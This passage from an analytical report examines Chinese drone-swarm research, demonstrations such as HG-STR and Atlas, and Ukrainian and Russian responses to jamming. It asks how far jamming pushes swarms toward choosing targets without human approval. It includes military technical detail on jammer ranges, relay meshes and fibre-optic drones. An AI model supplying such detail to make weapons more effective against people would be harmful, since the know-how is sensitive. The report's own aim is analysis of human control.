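Gan, Dong and colleagues simulated repairing the network either by having the drones around a gap close it themselves or by having a controller assign replacements from a common pool. When only a few drones were missing, the neighbours' own repairs took 38.5 per cent less time on average. As losses grew, a combination of central and distributed control became fastest, and under continuous interference it took 18.3 per cent less time than a purely distributed design. They found that some central coordination still helps, whereas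 PLA writers such as Zhang Yan and Wang Le present the distributed swarm as the natural answer to jamming.

*Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* comes closer to the situation that PLA authors describe. In its scenario, the chain of command may have broken down, and combat units form groups and divide up the work without it. The groups first bid for tasks, then the units within each group bid for their share, and they can swap in later rounds. The units don't need a commander, but they still need working communication links to bid.

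Some of the research that appears to concern jamming studies signal loss that no enemy causes. *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits* (2026), by Yang, Du and colleagues, simulates drones surrounding a fleeing target in a city, where buildings interrupt their signals. Methods for coping with lost messages may transfer to a jammed battlefield, but an enemy can also follow the swarm, change frequency or send false messages.

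Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Harbin Engineering University did model an opponent that changes its tactics, in 基于时空频谱感知的无人机群电磁对抗智能决策 (on intelligent decisions for drone swarms in electromagnetic combat). The drones in their model communicate, scout and jam. Each sees only part of the situation and has to infer the rest. Their method beat the alternatives at controlling the spectrum and avoiding clashes between friendly signals. These results cover only the radio contest, so they don't show that the swarm would find or hit the right target.

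### HG-STR and the 100 per cent kill rate

The Northwestern Polytechnical University simulation has attracted more attention than all of this work combined. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, called heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning (HG-STR). The journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* published the paper online on 8 May 2026. A Chinese national science fund and a state laboratory for airborne sensing paid for the research, which is evidence of official interest in the technology but not that the PLA has ordered a weapon.

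Each simulated drone keeps its own map of the battlefield as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a drone, a moving target or an area to search. Keeping these types separate lets the software learn that a line from a drone to a target means something different from a line between two drones. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* (2026), the data on each drone include its position, speed, remaining ammunition and earlier assignments, and the data on each target include how much more damage it would take to destroy it.

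A memory component keeps information about things the drone has lost sight of. Another component learns which messages from other drones to weight most heavily, which matters when few get through. The software then chooses a target or search area and decides how many resources to commit. This is difficult because the number of targets and drones keeps changing, and many neural networks take a fixed number of inputs.

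Zhang and colleagues describe a network that keeps breaking into fragments, and they test the method by making the drones' communication radius extremely short. Their abstract doesn't mention a jammer. DroneXL describes a more detailed model that links radar sites to terrain and to the jammers protecting them, but that description doesn't match the three types of point that the team lists.

A short radius is a reasonable first approximation to jamming, but real jamming would shrink the radius as the swarm approached the jammer, instead of setting one value everywhere. In the free-space example, the jammer limits links between the 0.1-watt drones to about 890 metres when they are 5 km from it and about 180 metres at 1 km. A radius also determines only whether a message arrives. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) reports that the team plans to address delayed signals and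 corrupted data in later work, both of which a real jammer or spoofer could cause.

IBTimes UK reports that the simulation had ten drones in an area 100 km by 100 km. Spread evenly, they would be about 32 km apart, farther than the operator was from the drone in the earlier example. At that distance, a 100-watt jammer anywhere in the area could cut a 0.1-watt link, and it could cut a 10-watt link from 18 km away. The drones might bunch together for an attack, but while searching they could not rely on the short links that make a tight swarm hard to jam.

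HG-STR raised the task completion rate by 37.14 per cent compared with traditional rule-based methods. If HG-STR completed every task, the rule-based methods completed about 73 per cent of them, or about 63 per cent if the gain is in percentage points. Global optimisation, which plans for the whole swarm at once, took seconds to make each decision, while HG-STR took milliseconds. It isn't clear from the abstract whether the slower method produced better plans. A global planner also needs information from the whole swarm in one place, which isn't possible when the network is broken, so it would be a weak baseline in the conditions that interest Zhang and colleagues.

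IBTimes UK reports that each decision takes 6.6 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a drone flies about 18 centimetres in that time and 28 metres in a second. Saving a few seconds is less important than it sounds for aircraft that need an hour to cross the area. But if a drone had to wait 30 seconds for a person's approval, it would fly about 830 metres in that time.

The 100 per cent kill rate comes from the press coverage, where it means that the ten drones found and destroyed all their assigned targets. The paper's abstract leads with other numbers and gives a task success rate of 94 per cent for the shortest communication radius, the condition closest to jamming. That is still impressive if the test was hard. The press accounts don't give the number of runs or targets the 100 per cent figure is based on. Even with no failures in a hundred runs, the true failure rate could be about 3 per cent.

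A more serious limit is that the model has a type of point for targets but none for civilian vehicles, friendly troops or decoys, so it cannot test how often the swarm would mistake one of them for a target.

The abstract does not claim that the swarm can operate without human input. That claim, which made the story famous, seems to have come from someone outside the team. SOFX attributes it to a Beijing defence expert who told the South China Morning Post that swarms might one day enter a jammed area with "a single final order: find and kill them all". Theatrum Belli's *Des chercheurs chinois publient un algorithme revendiquant un taux d'élimination* adds that the expert was anonymous and had no part in the study. IBTimes UK then presented the single order as the study's own "most striking claim", although the expert had been speculating about the future.

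The researchers describe more modest plans in a passage that SOFX quotes. They plan to make the software light enough for small onboard computers and to test it in "real-flight verification". Until then, the result has been shown only in simulation, unlike the swarms that China has flown in public.

### The operator in the models

In most of this research, the model includes no person because the engineers never put one in, not because the enemy has cut the link.

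| Study | What disrupts communication | Nearest thing to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Tong and colleagues (review) | Jamming, false signals, crowded spectrum | Control commands that need authentication |
| Pan and colleagues | Two noise jammers | A ground transmitter |
| Chen and colleagues | Changing link quality, cause not stated | Whoever receives the video and images |
| Yang, Yao and colleagues | Obstacles | None described |
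| Zou and colleagues (review) | Poor connectivity in combat | None among the key technologies |
| Gan and colleagues | Lost drones and interference | None described |
| *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration* | Damage to the command structure | The commanders whose work the units take over |
| Yang, Du and colleagues | Buildings | None described |
| Liu and colleagues | An adaptive opponent | None described |
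| Zhang and colleagues (HG-STR) | Short radio range and a fragmented network | None described |

Engineers normally leave people out of such models. A team that wants to know how fast a network can repair itself has no reason to simulate an officer. But a swarm's success in these models can't show that a human was unnecessary, because no version included one for comparison.

A fair test would compare three versions of the same swarm under the same jamming. One would turn back when it lost contact, another would keep searching but hold fire until it could contact a person for permission, and the last would attack on its own. PLA authors usually compare the first with the last, and the last will nearly always destroy more targets. Comparing the second with the last matters for human control because it would show how many targets the swarm loses by waiting for permission.

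HG-STR would be a good place to try this, since its drones already store target data and share information when they can. In the example with the jammer beside the target, one drone could fly 9 km back to where the operator link works, send a picture and return with the operator's answer. At 100 km/h, the round trip would take about 11 minutes. The launcher could drive more than 5 km in that time, but the other drones could follow it while they waited.

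## Demonstrations and exercises in China

A state-owned company, a military university and at least one army brigade have publicly shown drone swarms in flight since 2020. Real flights expose swarms to problems that a simulation can leave out, such as wind, engine failures and drones getting in each other's way. But video of a flight rarely shows whether the drones are coordinating or following a stored plan, and jamming is invisible. The table compares the main demonstrations.

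| Showing | Who ran it | Jamming of the swarm's own links | How the swarm got its targets | Use of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and helicopter launches, 2020 | CETC | No mention | Unclear | The test report lists precision strikes |
| Launcher for up to 200 drones, May 2021 | CETC | No mention | Unclear | No mention |
| Island-landing exercise, July 2021 | An army brigade | No mention | The drones scouted for troops | Accounts differ |
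| One soldier with 200 drones, January 2026 | National University of Defense Technology | Interference, from an unnamed source | Unclear | Unclear |
| Atlas, March 2026 | CETC's system, with an engineer presenting | No mention | People named the type of target, and the system found it among three | One drone hit the target |

### From truck launches to a landing exercise

CETC launched fixed-wing drones from a hovering helicopter and from a truck that could launch 48 at a time. Ditter takes these details from a 2020 report by a drone research institute at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The institute said the drones also flew in formation and changed formation, and it described the flights as the first practical test of fixed-wing swarms for ground surveillance and precision strike.

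Formation flying is weak evidence of self-direction, because scripted light-show drones also change formation. A better test would be to remove a few drones without warning and see whether the others close the gap. In 2021, writers in *Ship Electronic Engineering*, a journal of the state shipbuilding company, said that Chinese swarm research had until then focused mainly on "large-scale formations and control", while American researchers had moved on to combat missions. The CETC flights fit that description fairly well. The focus on formations also helps explain why researchers at the National University of Defense Technology still called the field theoretical in the year of the flights.

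The word "swarm" in a product's name is even weaker evidence. Murray and Dominguez's *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV ‘mothership’* reports a test flight of a large drone that carries smaller ones for reconnaissance and attack. The company called it an "unmanned airborne swarm system". The published image from the company's video shows the large drone releasing a single small one, so it cannot demonstrate coordination.

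In May 2021 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported that CETC had tested a launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the air force's command college, told viewers that the test was a very important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

That July, a combat unit was shown using a drone swarm for the first time. According to Ditter, CCTV broadcast an exercise in which an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army used a swarm in a practice island landing for the first time. The 73rd belongs to the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan. An unstated number of small rotary-wing drones flew ahead of the landing force to find the enemy, and troops then attacked. Special forces already on the island flew handheld drones for reconnaissance, but that would not make those drones part of a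 swarm.

In CCTV's account, the exercise depended on the scouting drones getting information to the troops before the attack. A jammer that cut the link to the landing force would therefore have removed most of the drones' value. The drones could have flown back with recordings, but that would have delayed a landing already under way.

A later article in *Weapon*, the NORINCO journal, described a more aggressive swarm, in which some drones scouted, others carried equipment for electronic interference, and some "launched suicide attacks". The two accounts may be compatible, since a short television report can leave things out. But the suicide attacks are less certain than the scouting, because *Weapon* belongs to an arms maker and published its article after the event. Neither account establishes whether a person chose the targets. The interference equipment was meant for the enemy, so it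 is not evidence that anyone jammed the drones themselves.

The 2021 exercise resembles a plan that PLA researchers published the year before. For the landing phase of an island invasion, they wanted swarms to report small changes in the enemy's position to a command post, lure radars away from the main attack, jam air defences and destroy fortifications. A swarm can act as a decoy without an operator link, but it needs one to keep a command post informed. An exercise based on that plan would therefore test some tasks that a swarm could do with its link jammed and some that it couldn't, and the public accounts don't distinguish between them.

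Eastern Theater Command units made further reconnaissance flights in 2023, which suggests that the first exercise was more than a single event staged for television. However, reconnaissance requires little autonomous decision-making, because a person decides afterwards how to respond to what the drones find.

### One soldier and 200 drones

Of the teams in these demonstrations, Xiang Xiaojia's group at the National University of Defense Technology has the clearest connection to jamming. State television showed the group's anti-jamming work in August 2023. Xiang later appeared in a CCTV report on a larger test, which Asia Society (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. DroneXL (2026) describes footage of 200 fixed-wing drones taking off simultaneously from several vehicles under a single operator, and says the South China Morning Post and the Indian broadcaster NDTV were the first to report it abroad.

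The number of drones is impressive, and DroneXL notes that American systems have not publicly matched it. The "one soldier" figure is less useful, because one person may direct the flight but a unit with 200 drones needs many more people. If each vehicle carried 48 drones, as CETC's truck did in 2020, the unit would need five vehicles, each with a driver and probably someone to load it.

Accounts of the broadcast do not identify who produced the interference under which developers tested Xiang's anti-jamming algorithm. The strength and distance of the interference would matter even more. In the earlier example of a 100-watt jammer 5 km from a drone, the jamming was 160 times as strong as the commands from an operator 20 km away. If the operator were only 1 km away, as could easily happen on a test range, the jamming would be 0.4 times as strong as the commands, and even a radio with little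 protection would probably cope. Either test could be described as taking place "under interference", but only the one with the operator 20 km away would be good evidence of performance in combat.

The broadcast also included the claim that the drones keep cooperating after they lose contact with their operator. Engineers can test this without a jammer by switching off the operator's transmitter. That would show whether the drones can continue without orders, but not whether they can cooperate when the links between them are jammed.

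In a more convincing demonstration, the operator would first send an order that the drones obey, then engineers would turn on the jammer and show the same order failing. Without the failed order, viewers can't tell whether the jammer broke the link. The engineers could then give the swarm a problem it had not met before launch, such as a missing drone or a moved target.

### Atlas and the three targets

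On 25 March 2026, CCTV broadcast what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the broadcaster's description of the footage for foreign media, each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, the same number as CETC's truck in 2020. A swarm of 96 therefore needs two launch vehicles. CETC had already displayed the launcher at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024.

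With the three-second safety interval between launches, a vehicle needs about 2 minutes 20 seconds to launch all 48 drones. At 100 km/h, the first could be almost 4 km away by the time the last one left, so the early drones have to circle or fly slowly if the swarm is to form up tightly. This gives an enemy more time to notice them, but it also gives the operator a couple of minutes to call everything off while the drones are still close to the transmitter.

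For the strike, the organisers placed three similar-looking targets on a test range. Before the attack, the narrator of *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English version of the programme, says the swarm's main task is to "neutralize the command vehicle". People had therefore chosen the kind of target, and the system had to identify which of the three it was. If the footage is what it appears to be, the system did more than follow a flight path, but its task was much more limited than choosing what to attack in a landscape full of vehicles.

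One correct choice among three is weak evidence, since guessing would succeed a third of the time. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence, because guessing would produce them only once in 243 attempts. Even then, someone could have stored the command vehicle's position in the software beforehand. The organisers could rule that out by moving the targets after launch. They could also run some trials without a command vehicle, to see whether the swarm would hold fire or attack the nearest substitute.

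The accounts differ on the order of events, which matters for human control. CCTV+ and the Chinese text from CCTV's military channel, which Huanqiu published, put the reconnaissance and identification before the launcher opens. In the English version, the narrator first says that the cover has opened, and viewers then hear that the swarm has identified its target. If the system identified the command vehicle before launch, an operator could have checked the choice before any attack drone left its tube, whereas checking an identification made in flight would have required a working link. Television editors may have rearranged the scenes, so neither version is strong evidence of the actual order.

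There is firmer evidence that the operator link was working, at least from the drone to the ground. Zhang Wei, the engineer presenting the demonstration, invited viewers to watch the attack from the drone's camera and wondered aloud whether it would hit. If the footage was live, as Zhang's words imply, the drone was still sending video on its final approach. Someone could in principle have jammed only the commands to the drone, but CCTV+ mentions no jamming.

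The drone hit the target. CCTV+ says the drones can carry strike munitions, but its description of the footage does not establish whether this one carried a live warhead. A missing explosive would not weaken the result much, because hitting the target is the hard part of the test for a one-way attack drone. The film shows one drone hitting one of three targets that people had placed in a known area.

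The programme also describes the swarm as a whole. Some drones seal off an area from above, others search and circle below them, and a group at the bottom waits in reserve. The narrator says that a reserve drone can immediately replace one that is lost. This would make up for losses to gunfire, but it would not help against a jammer that covered all three layers.

The English version also casts doubt on the "zero signal" claim that the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes from CETC's engineers. It uses very similar words to describe a goal, which is for drones to understand their teammates' intentions without communication signals, navigate without satellites, and "ultimately" work without human control across air, land and water. If both are translations of the same passage, CETC was describing what it hopes to build. The word "teammates" also suggests that the passage is about losing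 the links between drones, not just the link to the operator.

In a later segment of the same programme, a laser blinds a drone flying at 50 to 80 metres, and the narrator introduces a container-sized jamming system. The organisers could have tested Atlas against that jammer, which would have made the film far more informative.

A Tom's Hardware article republished by EMSNow reports that the armed "robot wolves" that can work alongside Atlas identify targets by themselves but need a human to confirm a strike. Soldiers can direct them by voice, with a glove or with a control stick on a rifle. The confirmation requirement may not apply to Atlas, whose drones fly much further from the people directing them. If it does, a drone that loses contact before confirmation should not attack, and Atlas would gain much less from its ability to operate without a link.

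### What combat units have

Chen and Stewart judged in April 2025 that no public evidence showed swarm prototypes fully operational in line units, the PLA's ordinary combat formations. The strongest evidence to the contrary is the 2021 landing exercise, in which a line brigade used a swarm. But a unit can borrow equipment and the engineers who understand it for an exercise. A unit with a fully operational swarm would own the drones, train its own crews and be able to replace its losses.

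Neither of the 2026 broadcasts changes that judgement. A military university ran the January test. In March an engineer presented Atlas, and Huanqiu calls the person who controls its 96 drones a technician (技术人员). The broadcasts suggest, though, that the prototypes have become larger and perhaps better at identifying targets. DroneXL similarly describes HG-STR, the simulated swarm with the perfect kill rate, as an algorithm and "not a fielded weapon".

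The evidence that units have other kinds of drones is stronger. Experts told The Cipher Brief that the PLA is giving its infantry small drones that carry up to three grenades, but a single soldier can fly one. *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (2025), published in the US Army's *Red Diamond*, describes a training mission in which a drone relayed targeting data between helicopters flying too low for radar to detect, and the helicopters locked onto their target and completed the attack. The PLA used this drone to maintain communications rather than to prepare for losing them.

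PLA units also practise defending against many drones at once. Asia Society describes CCTV footage from 4 January 2026 in which a navy unit used shipborne missiles and other interception systems against several waves of mock suicide drones flying very low over the sea. Crews learn about numbers and timing from such an exercise, whether or not the attacking drones coordinate.

Spending is another indirect sign. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, refers to the PLA's long-standing investment in AI-enabled swarms. Ditter cites a financial report on a Chinese drone maker that put military demand for drones at about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 and forecast more than 10 billion a year by the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does,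 so it is not a record of orders. It also covers drones of every kind.

Manufacturers are meanwhile offering the PLA both ways of dealing with jamming. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's September 2026 survey of Chinese drone products found a data link with a range of 100 km, which could help an operator stay in contact with a drone, and a module that gives a small quadcopter "autonomous target recognition", which may let it work without an operator. The institute thinks the module's maker, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, is probably looking for military contracts.

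A photograph of Atlas launchers in a brigade's vehicle park could show that the brigade had them, but not how their drones were programmed. Ditter points out that the same drone hardware can perform many different tasks depending on its programming. For example, the same 48 drones could be programmed either to turn back or to attack when they lost contact.

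## What the war in Ukraine shows about cut and protected links

Russia and Ukraine have both flown huge numbers of drones while trying to jam each other's, so their war is the best combat test of the argument from jamming. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian participants, reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles. Each usually has its own pilot, so the war tests claims about links much better than claims about swarms.

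### How often jamming stops a drone

Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare directorate of Ukraine's Ground Forces, said in an interview that jamming neutralises more than half of Russia's aerial targets, according to Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*. Skoretskyi was assessing his own service, and the figure combines drones that lost their control channel, video or satellite navigation. Only the first two involve the link to the operator, and losing satellite navigation can also defeat a self-directed swarm.

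Other accounts from the front are very different. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, says in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* that his equipment struggled once drones controlled by fibre-optic cable arrived in 2025. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* found that Russian jamming had not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, because the drones' control signals hop between frequencies. Video remained a weak point for both armies. Schwennesen also judged Russia much better at drowning out signals with noise than at systematic spoofing.

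These accounts are easier to reconcile if we know which drones each person is counting. Suppose jammers stop 60 per cent of radio-controlled drones and none of those on cables. Jamming then stops 48 per cent of all drones if 20 per cent use cables, but only 18 per cent if 70 per cent do, even though the jammers work equally well in both cases.

Estimates of the share of drones controlled by cable vary widely. In October 2025 a Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv put it at 20 to 30 per cent of the Russian drones in his unit's area, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped*. An officer interviewed for Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) said in January that it was no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia in April. Vivdych (2026) reported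 in *20% to 70%* that by September cables controlled 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure doesn't show that the whole front changed as quickly.

The war therefore confirms that a capable enemy will contest the spectrum and that ordinary radio links often fail, but it doesn't confirm that they fail everywhere. Molloy found that there are too few jammers, covering too few frequencies, to protect the whole front, which leaves gaps for pilots to use. Pilots can also make gaps themselves, and one of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone to destroy the jammer before the other FPV drones followed.

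### New frequencies and relay chains

The cheapest way to counter a jammer is to use a frequency it does not cover. In 2023 most FPV drones worked around 868 or 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 they used frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so defenders needed many more jammers. Some drones also carry mobile-phone SIM cards and take orders through Ukraine's own commercial networks. The cost is mainly for new circuit boards, antennas and software, but it recurs because the enemy adapts too. A pilot told Molloy that, with luck and no jamming, better antennas and signal boosters let a small commercial drone fly 15 km out and back instead of 3 km.

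Relay chains reach much farther. In a mesh network, every drone carries a modem that relays messages for the others, so an operator can control a distant drone through those in between. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) reports that Russian chains can keep a stable connection 150 to 175 km beyond the farthest ground station, about twice the distance documented in 2025. The drones in these chains include the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone.

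Russia adopted these networks faster after losing a different link. In February 2026 the satellite internet service Starlink disabled thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals that Russian forces were using, including some that controlled Gerans, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. A military can therefore lose a link without being jammed if someone else owns it. Russia responded by building another link and keeping its operators. It may have lacked software good enough to replace them, so its choice does not prove that links are better than autonomy.

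A defender protecting one fuel depot needs only to drown out the receiver of the drone attacking it. The same Euromaidan Press article argues that a defender must jam every drone in the network, but that is true only of breaking the whole mesh. An earlier article, Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025), reports that operators keep control even when defenders shoot down 80 per cent of the drones. Ten relays spread evenly over 150 km leave gaps of about 14 km. If 80 per cent are lost, the two survivors leave gaps of 50 km even if they are evenly spaced, and the signal across each gap is about 13 times weaker. A strong modem might manage that without jamming, but it would have much less margin against jamming.

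The mesh modems on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, have only two 5-watt channels, according to UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones*. The Molniya also transmits an analogue video signal to draw Ukrainian jamming away from its real control channel. The mesh network also needs ground towers and aircraft that stay aloft to relay messages.

Delay is the main limit on range. A drone flying at 180 km/h travels 50 metres for every second of video delay. Militarnyi reports that this matters little to Russia because it mostly attacks stationary targets, such as railway and fuel facilities. IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* describes the technology being used against moving targets as well, which suggests that the delay is tolerable at least over shorter chains.

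### Control by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre that carries its commands and video in place of radio, so jammers cannot interrupt the link. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov first documented a Russian one on 7 March 2024, and the drones appeared in large numbers that August during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, according to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*.

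In January 2026 most units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 km, while some crews were learning to fly them 40 to 50 km. Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* describes 65 km spools shown on Russian channels. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company now offers reels of 70, 80 and 100 km on the Russian market for 300 yuan a kilometre. The sale of 100 km reels does not show that crews fly that far, because a drone must be able to carry the reel and still lift a useful warhead.

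At that price, the fibre for a 20 km flight costs about $900. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled paying $1,000 for 500 metres when his company built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022. The price per kilometre has since fallen by a factor of about 44.

The cable creates problems of its own:

- Spools weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries and changes how the drone handles.
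- Fibre catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Kursk, pilots had to fly so slowly that soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.
- A kink or a badly wound spool can end the flight. Crews told Ukrainska Pravda of driving under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.
- A shining fibre once led Ukrainian troops back to the Russian pilot, but Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones* reports that the busiest battlefields now hold too many old fibres to follow.

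Fibre supply is another weakness, though not for China, which has over 60 per cent of the world's fibre production capacity, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. Safronov cites reports that China sent Russia more than 500,000 km of fibre in August 2025. The maker of one Russian drone with a range of up to 40 km claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 of them a month. If the August shipment were a typical month's supply, it would provide only 10 km of fibre per drone, so either most spools are short, much of the fibre comes from elsewhere or the claim is inflated.

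Most of the evidence that fibre-optic drones work is indirect. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92 per cent of that number in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is nearly three times the monthly rate of 2025. An army under this much pressure would be unlikely to buy so many if they didn't work, but delivery figures don't measure how often the drones hit their targets. Russia is also extending fibre-optic control to larger aircraft. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports wider use of cable-controlled Molniyas in November.

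Cables protect a swarm's links but don't solve the shortage of pilots. A swarm of 96 drones would also trail 96 fibres, which would tangle if the drones crossed paths. The operator could instead run a cable to one lead drone and connect it to the others by short radio links, but the enemy could then cut the operator off from the swarm by shooting down the lead drone.

### Software for the last stretch

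The fourth answer is software that guides the drone after the link fails near the target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while he still has a picture, and the software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone into it. Molloy lists this "autonomous terminal guidance" and fibre-optic cable as the two main upgrades that armies have made to FPV drones in response to jamming.

The Lowdown Blog (2026) claims that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones can lock on to a target without a live connection to a pilot, which leaves a $1.5 million Russian jammer with "nothing left to break". The quoted phrase is too strong if the pilot has to choose the target first, because a jammer with enough range can break the link before anyone has seen the target. Reliable figures for the software's cost and hit rate are scarce, so the case for it rests more on its adoption than on measured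 results.

The tracking software's useful range depends on how far away the camera can make out the target. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its pilot 1 km from a vehicle needs 36 seconds to reach it, and a truck driving at 30 km/h moves 300 metres in that time. The software has to track the same truck throughout, even through smoke or past similar trucks. If it loses the truck and locks onto another object, it has in effect chosen a target, even though nobody designed it to. Designers can reduce this danger by making the drone break off its attack when the image changes too much.

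### Where the human decision falls

| Answer to jamming | What the person chooses | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| New frequency | One target, on live video | When jamming reaches the new frequency |
| Relay chain | One target, on slightly delayed video | When the last relay loses the drone |
| Fibre-optic cable | One target, on live video | Just before impact, unless the cable breaks |
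| Last-stretch software | One target, before the link fails | When the link fails |
| Flight to fixed coordinates | A place, before launch | Launch, if the drone has no link |

The drone does not search for and choose its own target in any of these cases, so jamming alone does not require a swarm to do so. Advocates of self-directed swarms have to show that the alternatives fail for a particular mission, and that a swarm that turned back or waited would lose more than the mission was worth.

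One of Molloy's interviewees described fibre-optic drones that land near a road and wait for a vehicle before taking off to strike it. Such a drone can wait for hours, and the cable lets a person inspect each vehicle that passes. A drone without a link would have to be programmed either to attack anything that matched a description or to stay on the ground.

### Swarms in combat

The best-known combat use of cooperating drones involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. *The Brave New World of Drone Swarms*, published by The Cipher Brief, cites a Wall Street Journal report that battlefield units had used the software more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. A hundred missions with eight drones each would involve 800 drones, less than half a per cent of what Ukraine was using each month. The summary of the missions doesn't establish who chose the targets or whether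 jamming had cut off the operators, so the missions show little more than that small teams of drones can cooperate in combat.

A large drone attack can still depend on human operators. Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation of June 2025 sent more than 100 FPV drones against Russian air bases, but The Cipher Brief notes that it relied heavily on human direction. The Institute for the Study of War reports a defence-industry source's claim that new software lets one Russian operator control several FPV drones by switching between them while the others fly in cruise control. This reduces the number of pilots needed, but the drones are not coordinating with each other.

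Samuel Bendett, an adviser at CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a swarm exist but have not yet "really come together". He said a swarm needs, among other things, secure communication among its members and with the ground stations that launched it. Mike Studeman, a retired American rear admiral who once commanded the Office of Naval Intelligence, thought true swarms were "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations, partly because an enemy would jam them. Both were speaking in 2025, and the field moves quickly. By then, the war in Ukraine had brought several years of intense jamming and every incentive to build self-directed swarms, but it had produced only groups of eight drones.

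### What Chinese authors conclude

Chinese military writers have followed the war closely. In 2023 an author in *Defense Science and Technology Industry*, the magazine of China's defence-industry regulator, called drones "indispensable" to both sides and listed the weaknesses they had shown. According to Ditter, one was the lack of jammers or other countermeasures on larger drones. The author wanted the PLA to hold regular drills in drone attack and defence, study swarm operations and electronic countermeasures, and examine shortcomings in communications and in combining intelligence. These recommendations support work on both swarms and better links, but the author did not rank one above the other.

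Other articles in Ditter's survey tend to favour links, usually without arguing the point. The 2023 *Small Arms* article on Russia's anti-drone gun credits Ukraine's success against Russian infantry mainly to large numbers of small reconnaissance drones and modified attack drones. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy applied lessons from Ukraine directly to "using drones to combat Taiwan". They want drones to warn ships of incoming missiles, jam Taiwanese radars and report promptly to a command ship. A jammed link would stop the drones from warning ships or reporting to the command ship, even if they could make decisions for themselves.

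Zhang Pengfei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when communication is blocked, a swarm's function is "limited or even useless". This is the closest any passage comes to the premise that a disconnected swarm is useless. They gave it as a reason to jam enemy swarms, but a designer of Chinese swarms could take it as a reason either to protect communication or to build swarms that can operate without it.

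None of the articles on Ukraine that Ditter describes concludes from the war that swarms should choose their own targets. But his sources end in 2024, the year fibre-optic drones first appeared at scale, so they could hardly have compared cables with autonomy. PLA authors may well have done so since.

Recent training reports suggest that units have begun to train for this problem. In September 2026 People's Daily Online described an air force drill in which students defended a radar site with small drones. Strong interference filled one crew's screen with snow. The crew was ordered to switch to an anti-jamming frequency and start target recognition (切换抗干扰频率，启动目标识别), after which the drone marked three groups of approaching troops. When it found a command vehicle, a commander tapped a screen to order the strike. The instructor said the whole sequence, from detection to damage assessment, took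 tens of seconds. This was a student exercise with simulated fire, but it combined a jam-resistant link with target-recognition software and left the decision to strike to a person.

PLA Daily reported on a November drill in which an infantry unit of the 75th Group Army practiced defending against drones in a forest. The unit tried to jam one drone, but the sound of rotors grew louder and a whole formation attacked. A soldier first hit the lead drone with a counter-drone gun, and the squad then broke up the "swarm" (蜂群). Many such guns are themselves jammers, so it is unclear from the account whether a bullet or a stronger signal stopped the lead drone. Either way, the exercise planners expected jamming to fail at least once.

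The article also describes an earlier exercise in which infantry hid under trees and camouflage, but a drone with a thermal camera detected them and, because its link was working, could send their position to the artillery. The brigade responded by making counter-drone training compulsory for its infantry.

### Across the Taiwan Strait

An advocate of self-directed swarms can reply that Ukraine is the wrong model. The armies there face each other across a land front, where a drone with a normal 20 km fibre-optic cable can reach many worthwhile targets and Russia can build radio towers behind its lines. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest and about 180 km on average. A 20 km cable would run out less than a fifth of the way across, and even a 100 km cable would fall short.

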